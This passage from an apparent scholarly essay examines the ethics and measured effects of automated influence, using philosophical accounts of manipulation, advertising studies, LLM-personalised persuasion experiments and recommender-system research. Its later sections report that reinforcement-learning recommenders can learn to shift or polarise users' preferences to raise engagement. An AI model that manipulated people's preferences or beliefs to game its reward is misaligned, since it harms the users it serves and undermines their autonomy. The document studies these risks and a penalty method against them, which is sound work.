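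On this view, it doesn't matter whether the influencer is selfish. Jongepier and Wieland imagine someone who borrows your money on a false promise to repay it, invests it, and gives everything to a charity you want to support. You get something you wanted, but the borrower has still used you as a mere means. Ignorance isn't always an excuse. If a political party pays an advertiser a bonus for every extra voter and deliberately avoids asking about the advertiser's methods, the party may be using those voters too. The same would apply to an insurer that told its software to sell policies and never checked how it sold them.

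However, people often influence each other without consent in ordinary life. A job applicant wears a good suit to impress the interviewer without asking whether she minds, though the suit is little evidence of how well he will work. He may be able to assume that she doesn't mind, because everybody dresses up for interviews, but then we need to know which kinds of influence people can assume others accept. That is hard to answer without already having some idea of which kinds are wrong.

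Another Kantian account, by Massimo Renzo, comes closer to the complaint about control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Renzo thinks that manipulators take over a person's ability to act on reasons and make it serve their own ends, rather than bypassing it. This fits Ruth's chat rather well, because the insurer wants her to think hard about her son so that she will buy. But Renzo also holds that a manipulator interferes with how well the target responds to her reasons, and a chatbot that gave Ruth good reasons might help her respond to them better.

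### Interference with the mind

Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), argues that we have a right against interference with our minds, similar to the one we have for our bodies. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), this right protects us against actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. A drug that made Ruth afraid of care bills would be a clear example, because it would frighten her just as much if the bills were tiny.

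Douglas thinks some psychological influences also infringe the right. These include subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which contain random prizes and condition players to keep opening them. In a post published by Zeringue (2026), Douglas writes that some familiar online influences, which people meet repeatedly, wrong them in the same way.

The book supports the right partly with intuitions about cases and partly with the idea that people own themselves. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) had already argued from consistency that if the law protects people's bodies against significant interference without their consent, it is hard to see why it should protect their minds any less. Someone might object that minds are different because other people affect them all the time, and we couldn't live together otherwise. Limiting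 the right to processes that are insensitive to reasons seems to meet this objection well, since it leaves people free to argue with each other.

It also leaves out the influence that makes Ruth's chat interesting. If the chatbot works only by giving her good reasons, it doesn't interfere with her mind in Douglas's sense, even if it works on every customer who uses it. (Mitchell and Douglas argue separately that rational persuasion can sometimes be wrong.) The feed fits Douglas's sense better, because seeing the same kind of story again and again can make an event seem common whether or not it is. But cheerful music in a café also changes people's moods without giving them any reason to be cheerful, and it doesn't seem to violate anyone's rights. Douglas can say that the change isn't significant, but then the definition depends heavily on what counts as "significantly" changing someone's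 mind.

### Whether there is a separate wrong at all

Every explanation so far has a counterexample, and some philosophers conclude that there is no single wrong to explain. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), argues that no feature such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy is present in all manipulation, so manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong. Cohen doesn't think it is inherently bad either, because it helps people cooperate and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or backfire. For example, it is kind for a host to distract a shy guest from her nerves so that she can enjoy the party.

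The host is a good example, but the argument from missing features has a gap, because someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself doesn't expect every case to involve some other wrong. Similarly, pain is bad even if all pains don't share some further bad feature.

Sophie Gibert takes a narrower position, which she calls the Reductive View. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts that some manipulation is wrong but thinks it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. One could make the same claim about control. In the cleaned-up chat, the insurer told no lies and used only what Ruth chose to tell it, so it did not infringe any of the obvious rights. A defender of premise 1 has to find another right that it infringed, or argue that people have a right against control itself.

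### Power over many people

On all these accounts, the wrong is something one party did to another. Some political philosophers think this misses the most serious problem with automated influence, which is the power it gives a few companies over everybody else. They call their approach structural because they study the arrangements that the separate messages create together.

They grant that a targeted message usually has little chance of changing what any one person does. But a campaign that reaches two million voters and changes the votes of one in 200 has moved 10,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close election, even though almost nobody who saw it has much of a complaint. This is called stochastic manipulation, where the effect on the group is fairly predictable even though the effect on each person is a matter of chance.

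On the structural view, how the election turned out matters less than the fact that a few people could influence it and had no right to. A government can at least claim authority from an election, but a platform has only its users' consent, and accepting terms of service to see family photographs doesn't seem to authorise anyone to influence a country's politics. The platform also knows how well its influence works, while everyone else has to guess. Even an ineffective system can do harm, because people stop trying to reason with opponents they believe are controlled by algorithms.

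The structural view also changes who can complain. Ruth can demand on her own behalf that the insurer not lie to her, but she can't demand a particular distribution of power by herself, because people have to decide that together. The remedy is also unclear, because taking the power from the companies means giving it to somebody else, and a government that could influence its own voters this well might be worse.

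The structural argument explains a lot about platforms but very little about individual cases. It is surely wrong for a carer to work on an elderly client until she changes her will, even though he has no power over the public. So the structural argument can't replace the others, though it may well describe a bigger problem.

### Two test cases

Ruth's employer gives its staff free access to a chatbot that acts as a financial adviser. It tells her at the start that it will try to get her to pay more into her pension, and that it will use her answers to choose its arguments. Everything it tells her is true and relevant. Of every 100 employees who talk to it, 97 do what it recommends. Ruth does too, and this leaves her better off. If the employer had chosen early mortgage repayment as the goal instead, 97 in 100 would have done that, and it would have done the staff just as much good.

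In the other case, the insurer secretly pays the platform to fill Ruth's feed with stories about ruined families on the evenings after she visits her mother in hospital. The insurer expects her to be frightened then. Ruth scrolls past the stories while thinking about dinner. They don't affect anything she believes, feels or does, and she never finds out.

| Explanation | The open adviser | The failed campaign |
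|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | Wrong only if autonomy takes more than reasoning well for yourself | Wrong only as an attempt |
| Acceptance of the process | Permissible if Ruth accepts it or would accept it | No new desire to assess |
| Hidden influence | Not wrong | Wrong as attempted manipulation |
| Induced mistakes | Not wrong | Wrong only as an attempt |
| Mere means | Wrong only if the employer doesn't care about consent | Wrong |
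| Mental interference | Not wrong | No interference took place |
| Power over many people | Depends on whom the employer answers to | Trivial alone, but the power behind it may not be |

Most people will probably think that the failed campaign was wrong. Nearly all the accounts are consistent with this judgement, since trying to do something wrong is usually wrong too. But on most of them, the attempt is wrong because of what would have happened if the plan had worked. On the mere-means account, the insurer has already committed the full wrong by the time Ruth starts scrolling.

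How serious a failed attempt is may depend on how likely it was to succeed. Defenders of the structural view argue for this with an example. Imagine a trick that works on one person in 100. A company tries it on 100 people, and one falls for it. Suppose that failing is nearly as bad as succeeding by the same method, and that a success is equally bad however likely it was. Then each of the other 99 people has nearly as serious a complaint as someone the company was almost certain to manipulate. That can't be right, so they conclude that a success is less serious when it was unlikely, because trying a method that will probably fail shows less disrespect. One could instead deny that failing is nearly as bad as succeeding. Either way, an influencer with a reliable method does more wrong than one with an unreliable method, which is roughly what the control objection would lead us to expect.

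Still, nobody controlled Ruth in the failed campaign. If the insurer wronged her, it did so by trying to control her or through its attitude toward her, and measuring its actual influence on her would not have revealed the wrong.

### What control itself explains

The open adviser is the harder case for premise 1. No account based on what was done to Ruth clearly implies that it was wrong, and many people will think this is the right result, because she heard good arguments, acted on them and benefited. Others will be uneasy that her employer could just as easily have got her to pay off her mortgage instead.

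We can test whether the unease is about control by removing the employer from the example. Suppose Ruth thinks about her finances alone one Saturday. Both options are equally good, and her choice depends on the weather, because rain makes her think about old age and sunshine makes her think about owning her house outright. Her decision depends on something arbitrary exactly as much as it did with the employer, but she has no complaint against the weather. If she has a complaint against her employer, it must be because her decision depended on another person's plan.

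Philosophers make a similar comparison when they discuss free will. De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024), survey views on which a manipulator's involvement matters to a person's freedom or responsibility. The standard problem for these views is a case in which a natural force does exactly what the manipulator did. If the victim is no freer in that case, the manipulator seems irrelevant. But the manipulator may matter for a reason other than the victim's freedom. Ruth could be equally free in both cases and still have a complaint only when there is a manipulator, because only a person can treat her as someone to be steered.

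An influence doesn't become innocent just because chance might have had the same effect. The employer therefore can't justify stepping in by pointing out that something arbitrary was going to decide the matter anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudging with a story about a crowded train. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The story doesn't show that the employer acts wrongly, since Jones obviously harms his rival and the employer does Ruth no harm.

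Control therefore explains a complaint about standing. An employer that can decide which of two good things Ruth does has taken charge of a decision that was hers to make, even if it decides well. An adult might have the same kind of complaint against a parent who still arranges her life, however tactfully. None of the other explanations captures this complaint when the influence is open and truthful and uses Ruth's reasoning. The complaint is probably not very serious when the outcome is good.

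Even people who accept the complaint should let Ruth waive it. As with the insurer's notice, agreeing to the conversation isn't enough if she doesn't know how strong the influence is. But if she knows the adviser's success rate and carries on because she would like somebody competent to sort out her pension, she is like Samantha at the hypnotist's, and it is hard to see how the employer wrongs her. (One could find out whether people would accept such an influence by telling them afterwards how it worked and asking.)

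So premise 1 is more plausible with an exception: exerting a controlling influence over another person's choice is pro tanto wrong unless that person accepts being influenced that strongly. It is less clear whether the exception also applies when nobody has asked the person but they would accept, for the same reason as in the surgeon case. The exception doesn't apply to an insurer that reports its chatbot's success rate to its shareholders but keeps it from Ruth.

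## How far targeted advertising controls what people do

Of the three influences on Ruth, the targeted video has the longest record of measurement, because advertisers have always counted who buys after seeing an advertisement. Those counts are easy to misread because of how the advertisement reaches her.

### From profile to purchase

Companies build a profile of Ruth from her searches, the pages she visits, her purchases, and facts such as her age and income. Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, distinguish several ways of choosing what to show her. Contextual advertising needs no profile, since it shows the insurer's video to anyone who searches for "nursing home costs". Behavioural advertising uses her past activity. Psychographic advertising appeals to her personality, for example by telling someone who likes to follow the crowd that a product is a best seller.

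Advertising software predicts how likely a person is to click or buy, based on what similar people did. Advertisers used to choose much of their audience themselves by listing the ages and interests they wanted, but they no longer have to. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes how Meta has moved to AI tools that find the audience using people's browsing, their purchases and the behaviour of users the algorithm considers similar.

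When Ruth opens a page with an empty advertising slot, an auction begins. If the insurer makes $200 on each policy and the software predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that she will buy one after seeing the video, showing it to her is worth up to two cents. Other advertisers' software also bids. The request, the bids, the choice of winner and the delivery together take less than a tenth of a second, according to Tim Hwang, who wrote a 2020 book on the online advertising market and is quoted in the philosopher Dylan White's *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*.

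The video plays, and the platform records whether Ruth clicks and whether she later buys the policy. It uses both facts to improve its next predictions. If she buys, the system usually counts the video as a success, whether or not it influenced her decision.

### People who would have bought anyway

Suppose the platform shows the video to 10,000 people who have recently searched for nursing homes, and 300 of them buy the policy. Among 10,000 people of the same age who haven't searched and don't see the video, 20 buy it. It looks as if the video made people 15 times as likely to buy.

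But people who search for nursing homes are already thinking about the cost of care. To measure the video's effect, the platform would have to hide it from a random selection of the searchers. Suppose it hides the video from another 10,000 of them, and 280 buy the policy anyway. The treatment effect, which is the difference the video made, is then 20 sales in 10,000, or 0.2 percentage points. If Ruth was one of the 300 buyers, the odds are 14 to 1 that she would have bought the policy without seeing the video.

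This is called a selection effect, because the high response comes from how the system selected the audience. It can even lead the system to the people it influences less:

| Group of 10,000 | Buy without the video | Buy after seeing it | Sales the video causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent searchers | 280 | 300 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 20 | 50 | 30 |

In this example, the video would have more effect on people who had never thought about care, but software that targets likely buyers will still choose the people who searched.

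Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, point out that few online campaigns include randomised experiments and that the effects of advertising tend to be small. Without randomisation, a slight difference between the people who saw an advertisement and the people who didn't can easily hide such small effects.

### Advertisements matched to personality

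The most prominent evidence that psychological targeting changes behaviour comes from three Facebook campaigns, reported by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. The researchers couldn't give millions of people a personality test, so they inferred personality from Facebook Likes. In a database of users who had taken such a test, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, while people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. In the campaign for a British beauty retailer, the researchers wrote some advertisements for introverted women and others for extraverted women, then showed both kinds to both audiences for a week.

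The campaign reached 3.13 million users and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. About 15 in 100,000 women bought after seeing a matching advertisement, compared with about 10 in 100,000 after seeing a mismatched one.

This comparison overstates the benefit of tailoring, because a retailer who couldn't tailor would show everyone the advertisement that sold best, rather than deliberately showing everyone the wrong one. Here the advertisements written for introverts sold best overall. They sold to 13.6 in 100,000 women across the two audiences, compared with 15.1 in 100,000 for matched advertisements. The added effect of tailoring, which is how much more a tailored message achieves than the best message given to everyone, was therefore about 1.5 purchases per 100,000 people, a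 difference so small that it could be due to chance.

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness to experience, roughly a taste for new things. People were 1.31 times as likely to install the app after a matching advertisement, but the match made a clear difference only to those low in openness. The third campaign advertised a game whose audience was mostly introverted, so Matz and colleagues tested the company's usual slogan, which promised "Intense action", against a gentler one about winding down after a hard day. The share of people who installed the game was 0.32% with the usual slogan and 0.37% with the gentler one.

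Even these modest figures may reflect more than the effect of matching. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, replied that the studies didn't adequately control for other factors that might be correlated with both the targeting and the purchases. More generally, a platform may continue to choose who sees each advertisement during an experiment. According to *A/B Testing Caution*, which summarises a 2025 paper by Braun and Schwartz, platforms' testing tools deliver each advertisement to a different mix of users. An advertiser might then conclude that one version had better wording when the algorithm had only shown it to people who were more likely to buy.

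### Matched messages written by AI

Two papers published in early 2024 tested whether language models could write a separate advertisement for every kind of person, which used to be slow and expensive.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven experiments with 1,788 participants. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In the most realistic experiment, they already knew the personalities of 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement based on their most unusual trait. People who saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. For Nike trainers, the difference was not statistically significant. Participants only said what they would pay and did not buy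 anything. In another experiment, personalised messages seemed more persuasive to people but did not significantly change what they said they would pay.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, asked people in Britain to rate real political advertisements, then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. People generally rated an advertisement as more persuasive when it matched their personality more closely, though the result for GPT-3 narrowly missed statistical significance. Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. That is hundreds of times the effect on purchases in the beauty campaign, but it counts anyone whose rating passes the midpoint of a five-point scale as persuaded, and giving a high rating is much easier than changing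 one's vote. Warnings don't seem to remove the advantage of matched advertisements (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

Both papers used models far weaker than current ones, so today's matched and generic messages are both probably better. The added effect of tailoring depends on how much better the matched messages are than the generic ones.

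Other evidence on political targeting is mixed. Simchon and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Haenschen as showing that microtargeted Facebook advertisements can raise turnout when a contest is close and the issue matters to voters. They cite another 2023 paper, by Tappin and colleagues, as showing that targeting can work with only one fact about each person, but they also cite experiments that found no benefit over a generic advertisement. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI persuasion moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but found no evidence that fitting the message to the person worked better than one generic message. Targeting can also backfire when the profile is wrong. Susser and Grimaldi describe a study in which appeals to born-again Christians won some of them over, but the candidate lost even more support among other people who saw the appeals.

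### White's case against the control argument

White thinks that critics of automated influence often rely on an argument they rarely state. White reconstructs it like this:

1. Things in our surroundings can capture our attention automatically.
2. We can't prevent this from happening.
3. The persuasive design of automated influence and the attention economy captures, and so controls, our attention in this way.
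4. Losing control of our attention over a long period is harmful.
5. So automated influence and the attention economy are harmful, because they reliably and frequently make us lose control of our attention.

The attention economy is the market in which people exchange their attention for online services. White first objects that attention doesn't work as premises 2 and 3 require. Psychologists used to divide attention into a top-down kind, which follows a person's goals, and a bottom-up kind, which goes to whatever stands out, such as a flashing banner. The control argument relies on bottom-up attention. But more recent research suggests that what people notice also depends on their feelings, motives and what they have found rewarding before. People who have seen thousands of banners may get better at ignoring them.

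This shows that flashing banners don't simply take over our attention, but it doesn't show that we can prevent other kinds of capture. White later cites an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (2011) that suggests we can't always do so. Participants learned to associate a colour with winning money. In a later task where the colour was irrelevant, it still slowed them down, even though they weren't trying to look at it and it didn't stand out physically. If past rewards can distract people from what they are trying to do, a company that has rewarded them for years may hold their attention more firmly than one that buys a flashing banner.

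The second objection is that most targeted advertising does very little. White, drawing mainly on Hwang, reports that about a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or come from bots, and that 8% of users made 85% of the clicks in a 2009 study. Most of those clicks came from loyal customers, who would probably have bought the product anyway. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44% of the people who saw them clicked, and now fewer than 1% do. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people aged 20 to 40.

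Some of this evidence is old, and Ruth is 58. Clicks are also a poor measure of influence. In the beauty campaign, matching an advertisement to a woman's personality affected purchases but not clicks. Still, the experiments on matched advertisements support White's general point, since even the successful ones changed very few purchases.

This second point matters much more than the first for the control objection to Ruth's video. A video could hold her full attention for 30 seconds without affecting whether she buys insurance.

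### Value collapse

White still thinks that automated influence does harm, and explains the harm with an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In value capture, a simplified version of a person's rich value, often a number, gradually replaces the original in their thinking. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring mainly about steps, even though health also involves sleep and food. If this continues, it can lead to value collapse. People attend to what they value, so once they value steps, they stop noticing experiences that might have shown them what steps leave out.

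White applies this to both ends of the advertising process. Platforms need to measure attention before they can sell it, so they build their services around likes and followers, and users may come to treat these as friendship. The advertisements then attach other values to products. A Nike advertisement may not need to produce a sale today if enough people come to think that cool people wear its shoes. On this view, people could still pay attention to other things, but they lose the motivation to do so.

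This explains how advertising that hardly changes any single purchase could still affect what people care about. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against the control argument. White relies on laboratory work, such as the experiment with colours, and accepts that laboratory conditions are very different from life online.

Value collapse can also happen without anyone being in control. A fitness company's customers, for example, can forget about sleep without anyone at the company intending it. If a brand sets out to change what people want and succeeds, the control objection could apply, because shaping someone's values is one way to determine what she chooses. But anyone raising it would have to show that the brand largely determined those values, and a person's idea of what is cool also comes from her friends, her school and other brands.

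### Harm from advertising that doesn't work

Three years before White's manuscript, Susser and Grimaldi answered critics who thought that ethical worries about targeting didn't matter because targeting didn't work. They argue that effectiveness and moral importance are separate questions. An app that gets people to take the medicine they want to take might be very effective and perfectly acceptable, while an ineffective influence might still be harmful. The platform has collected Ruth's search history whether or not the video persuades her, and useless advertisements can annoy people, lead them to look for ad blockers and make them distrust sellers in general.

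Susser and Grimaldi therefore want researchers to measure more than clicks and sales. For example, they suggest asking how hard an advertisement is to resist, and whether people feel used when they learn somebody targeted them.

A finding of weak effects can't settle the ethics of advertising, but it can weaken some objections, including the control objection, because premise 2 is about the influence's effects.

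### Whether people can turn the advertisements off

Even a weak influence may be hard to escape. Meta offers a "See less" button for topics that users would rather avoid. Castleman and Korolova tested it with 201 Facebook users and two topics that some people find distressing, parenting and body weight. They asked a random half of the participants to mark "See less" on their assigned topic. Both groups sent in advertisements from their feeds before this and twice afterwards, about a week apart, for a total of 3,868 advertisements.

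Among people assigned to parenting, the share of related advertisements fell from 16% to 14% for those who used the button and rose from 13% to 19% for those who didn't. Among those assigned to body weight, the share rose from 4% to 11% with the button and from 3% to 16% without it. These figures count a partly related advertisement as half. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

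The button may still have some effect, since the people who used it fared somewhat better on both topics. The study collected at most 22 advertisements from each person, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. But a user who wants the advertisements to stop can't rely on the button.

Castleman and Korolova suspect that the shift to AI targeting is the cause. Meta built the button for a system in which advertisers selected people by their interests. If an algorithm finds likely buyers of baby clothes without anyone selecting "parenting", there may be no listed interest to block. Meta's explanations of why a user is seeing an advertisement have a similar problem. For 67% of the advertisements for local businesses and services, the explanation gave only general facts, such as the user's age, language or country.

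Someone who has lost a child and keeps seeing advertisements for prams has a serious complaint about what she has to look at, but she may still find it very easy not to buy one.

### How much control is left

An ordinary targeted advertisement scores low on all three dimensions of control. It barely changes how likely a given person is to buy. The insurer can choose whether to bid for Ruth's attention, but it doesn't have one video that would reliably make her buy and another that would reliably stop her, and its rivals can bid for the next slot. Ruth can also ignore the video if she doesn't want the policy. Premise 2 is therefore false for the video, and the control objection fails for most advertising of this kind. Given the gaps in the evidence, the effects could be somewhat larger, but they would have to be enormous for Ruth's decision to be "largely up to the insurer".

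Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, argues that targeting a sales trick at likelier buyers doesn't by itself make it worse for autonomy. Holmen compares two shops that want to sell more bread makers. Both show customers an expensive model first so that the ordinary one seems cheap, but one shop emails random addresses and the other emails people whose data suggest they want a bread maker. Holmen argues that if the trick undermines autonomy, it does so in both cases. Targeting would make it worse if personal data let the second shop successfully exploit more people's weaknesses, which Holmen treats as an open empirical question.

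The control objection also depends on this question, and average effects can't answer it. In the insurance example, the video caused 20 extra sales among 10,000 people. An insurer that doesn't know who those 20 people are controls none of them, because as far as it can tell, the video makes each person only slightly more likely to buy. If it could identify them beforehand, it could decide whether each of them bought by choosing whether to show them the same video. Better prediction can therefore give an advertiser more control even if its advertisements never become more persuasive.

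This is why Ruth's video is so different from the casino app that sends a gambler free spins when his resolve is weakest. A study of all the app's customers might find that the free spins hardly changed how much the average person gambled, even though they controlled what this gambler did nearly every night.

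## How recommender systems shape choices and preferences over time

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person, from far more than anyone could look at. Netflix uses one to fill its homepage, and Facebook, TikTok and X use them to order their feeds. Unlike an advertiser who pays for half a minute to tell Ruth something, a recommender has no message of its own. It repeatedly determines what people see "first and next", as Brown puts it in *Recommended Selves* (2025). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tracked people's use of X and found that half of the participants saw at least 94 posts a day, which is more than 2,800 a month. We therefore can't infer much about the effect of a feed from the weak effect of one advertisement. One story about care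 bills might do almost nothing to Ruth, but several hundred might change what she thinks is normal.

### The learning loop

Brown describes four stages, following an account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The platform removes posts that break its rules, then narrows what is left, which may be millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. It scores each of these by how engaging it expects the user to find it. Finally it adjusts the order, for example so that the top ten posts don't all come from one account. A simplified version of the scoring formula is:

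Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P is a predicted probability. A post earns as many points for a 5% chance that Ruth will share it as for a 50% chance that she will like it. No term in the formula concerns insurance or what Ruth ought to believe about it.

The platform then records what Ruth does and uses it to improve its next predictions, repeating a loop of predicting, ranking, observing and updating. But the software learns only from what it has shown. If it never shows Ruth a gardening video, it gets no data showing that she would have watched it to the end.

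*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform, which ran a campaign to reduce late-night use with videos of celebrities urging people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform moved these videos up the feeds of a random group of users. Their late-night use instead rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and their overall use by 2.18%, and both effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. Their responses to the campaign videos provided that evidence, and the algorithm went on recommending similar videos.

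The best figures on how far recommendations change what people choose come from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Netflix employees, models how two million American users chose among about 7,000 titles. It estimates that viewing would fall by 16% if recommendations were random, and by 12% if everyone were recommended the most popular titles. Most viewing would apparently continue without personalisation, although people might watch different things.

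Zielnicki and colleagues also compared how likely people are to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them with how likely the average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Just over half of the gap (51.3%) is a selection effect, like the one among people who searched for nursing homes, because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Only 6.8% is the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 41.9% arises because Netflix recommends titles to the people whom recommendations influence most. These are estimates from a model whose predictions matched the results of a randomised experiment fairly well. If the estimates are right, Netflix is much better than Ruth's insurer at finding people whose choice it can change.

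### Why it can pay to change the user

The simplest recommender shows whatever the user is most likely to engage with now. Companies including YouTube and Meta have also worked on recommenders that maximise engagement over the long run. They usually train these systems by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many strategies and keeps those that earn the most total reward.

Some tastes are easier for a recommender system to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who have them click more predictably. If what a user sees can change what they like, a system trained on long-run results may do better by shifting the user towards an easier taste than by serving the one they have. This can happen without any engineer having thought of it, because training reinforces whatever improves those results.

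*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models how recommendations change a user's preferences. A list of numbers, uₜ, represents her preferences at time t, and another list, xₜ, describes the content of the item she picks. Her engagement is uₜ · xₜ, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The recommender follows a policy, a rule for choosing what to offer next given everything it has offered and she has picked. What it offers affects her next preferences, uₜ₊₁, which it can't observe directly.

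To judge a policy, we need something to compare those changes with. Carroll and colleagues propose two baselines that they regard as fairly safe. One is the preferences the user started with. The other is how her preferences would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. If vₜ stands for her preferences under a baseline, the policy's distance from it is the expected value of:

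D = the sum over time of (uₜ · xₜ − vₜ · xₜ)

D is large when she engages with items that she wouldn't have cared for if her preferences had followed the baseline. The penalised recommender then maximises:

total engagement − a × D(initial) − b × D(natural)

The weights a and b set how much departures from each baseline count.

Suppose Ruth's feed contains only gardening videos and stories about care bills, and we follow her for two days. On the first day, her preferences are 0.6 for gardening and 0.4 for care stories. Seeing a gardening video doesn't change them, but seeing a care story worries her, and the next day they are 0.3 for gardening and 0.9 for care stories. With a random feed, they would have drifted to 0.6 and 0.5. The penalised score below gives each penalty a weight of one third.

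| | Gardening on both days | Care stories on both days |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement on day 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Engagement on day 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total engagement | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Same items, valued by her initial preferences | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Same items, valued by her natural preferences | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Penalised score | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A short-sighted recommender shows her gardening, which scores 0.6 on the first day, compared with 0.4 for care stories. A long-run recommender shows her care stories despite the lower first-day score, because making her anxious brings the total to 1.3. For care stories, D is 0.5 from the first baseline and 0.4 from the second, so the penalty subtracts 0.3 from that total and gardening again has the higher score.

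The formula would treat Ruth the same way if she had come to love opera, because D shows only that her tastes have moved and that the recommender gained from it. It doesn't distinguish an acquired taste from an acquired fear. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless policies, and say that nobody should want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. The random baseline isn't neutral either, since a random selection from a platform full of frightening videos will mostly be frightening.

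They tested the idea on simulated users. The table gives average engagement over 1,000 runs, valued in the same three ways as in Ruth's example.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, by recommending items that users would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might be reluctant to accept. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' preferences, though less, so a platform can't avoid the problem just by not planning ahead.

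Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users, specifying their preferences and the rule by which those preferences changed. They adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be able to satisfy. They also made users' choices easier to predict for some tastes than for others, so that a long-run recommender would have something to gain from changing users' tastes. The results show that this incentive can affect a recommender in simulation, but not whether it does so on any actual platform. A real company would have to infer preferences from clicks. When the researchers trained a model to do that, the penalised recommender still scored far better on the three measures combined, but the model had to assume how people's preferences lead to their choices.

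### Polarising users in order to please them

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) show that a recommender system can learn an odd strategy. Their software made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. The simulation included a simple form of polarisation, in which seeing the other side's articles made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's.

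The software used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify a user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now wanted more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist articles to centrist users. A crude strategy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, scored about as well. Even so, every repeat of the training produced the polarising strategy.

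This result also comes from simulated users, and the researchers built the polarisation into the simulation. Piccardi and colleagues point out that field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's more lasting contribution is their definition of user tampering. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it would have learned to recommend something different had recommendations not affected people's later preferences. This distinguishes a system that changes people as a side effect from one that makes its recommendations because they change people. The definition is rather broad, since it also covers an app that starts beginners on easy guitar songs so that they will enjoy harder ones later.

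### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta changed Facebook and Instagram users' feeds, for example by removing reshared posts or by showing the newest posts first instead of using the algorithm's ranking. These changes had no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Researchers later ran experiments without the platforms' help and found effects, most of them small.

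Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. The experiment lasted ten days, with reordering on the last seven. One group saw 91% fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. Afterwards, they rated people in the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of these posts rated people in the other party 2.5 degrees colder. The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they reported feeling over the week. Time spent on X didn't change significantly. When participants were asked later whether the extension had affected their experience, 74% said they had noticed nothing.

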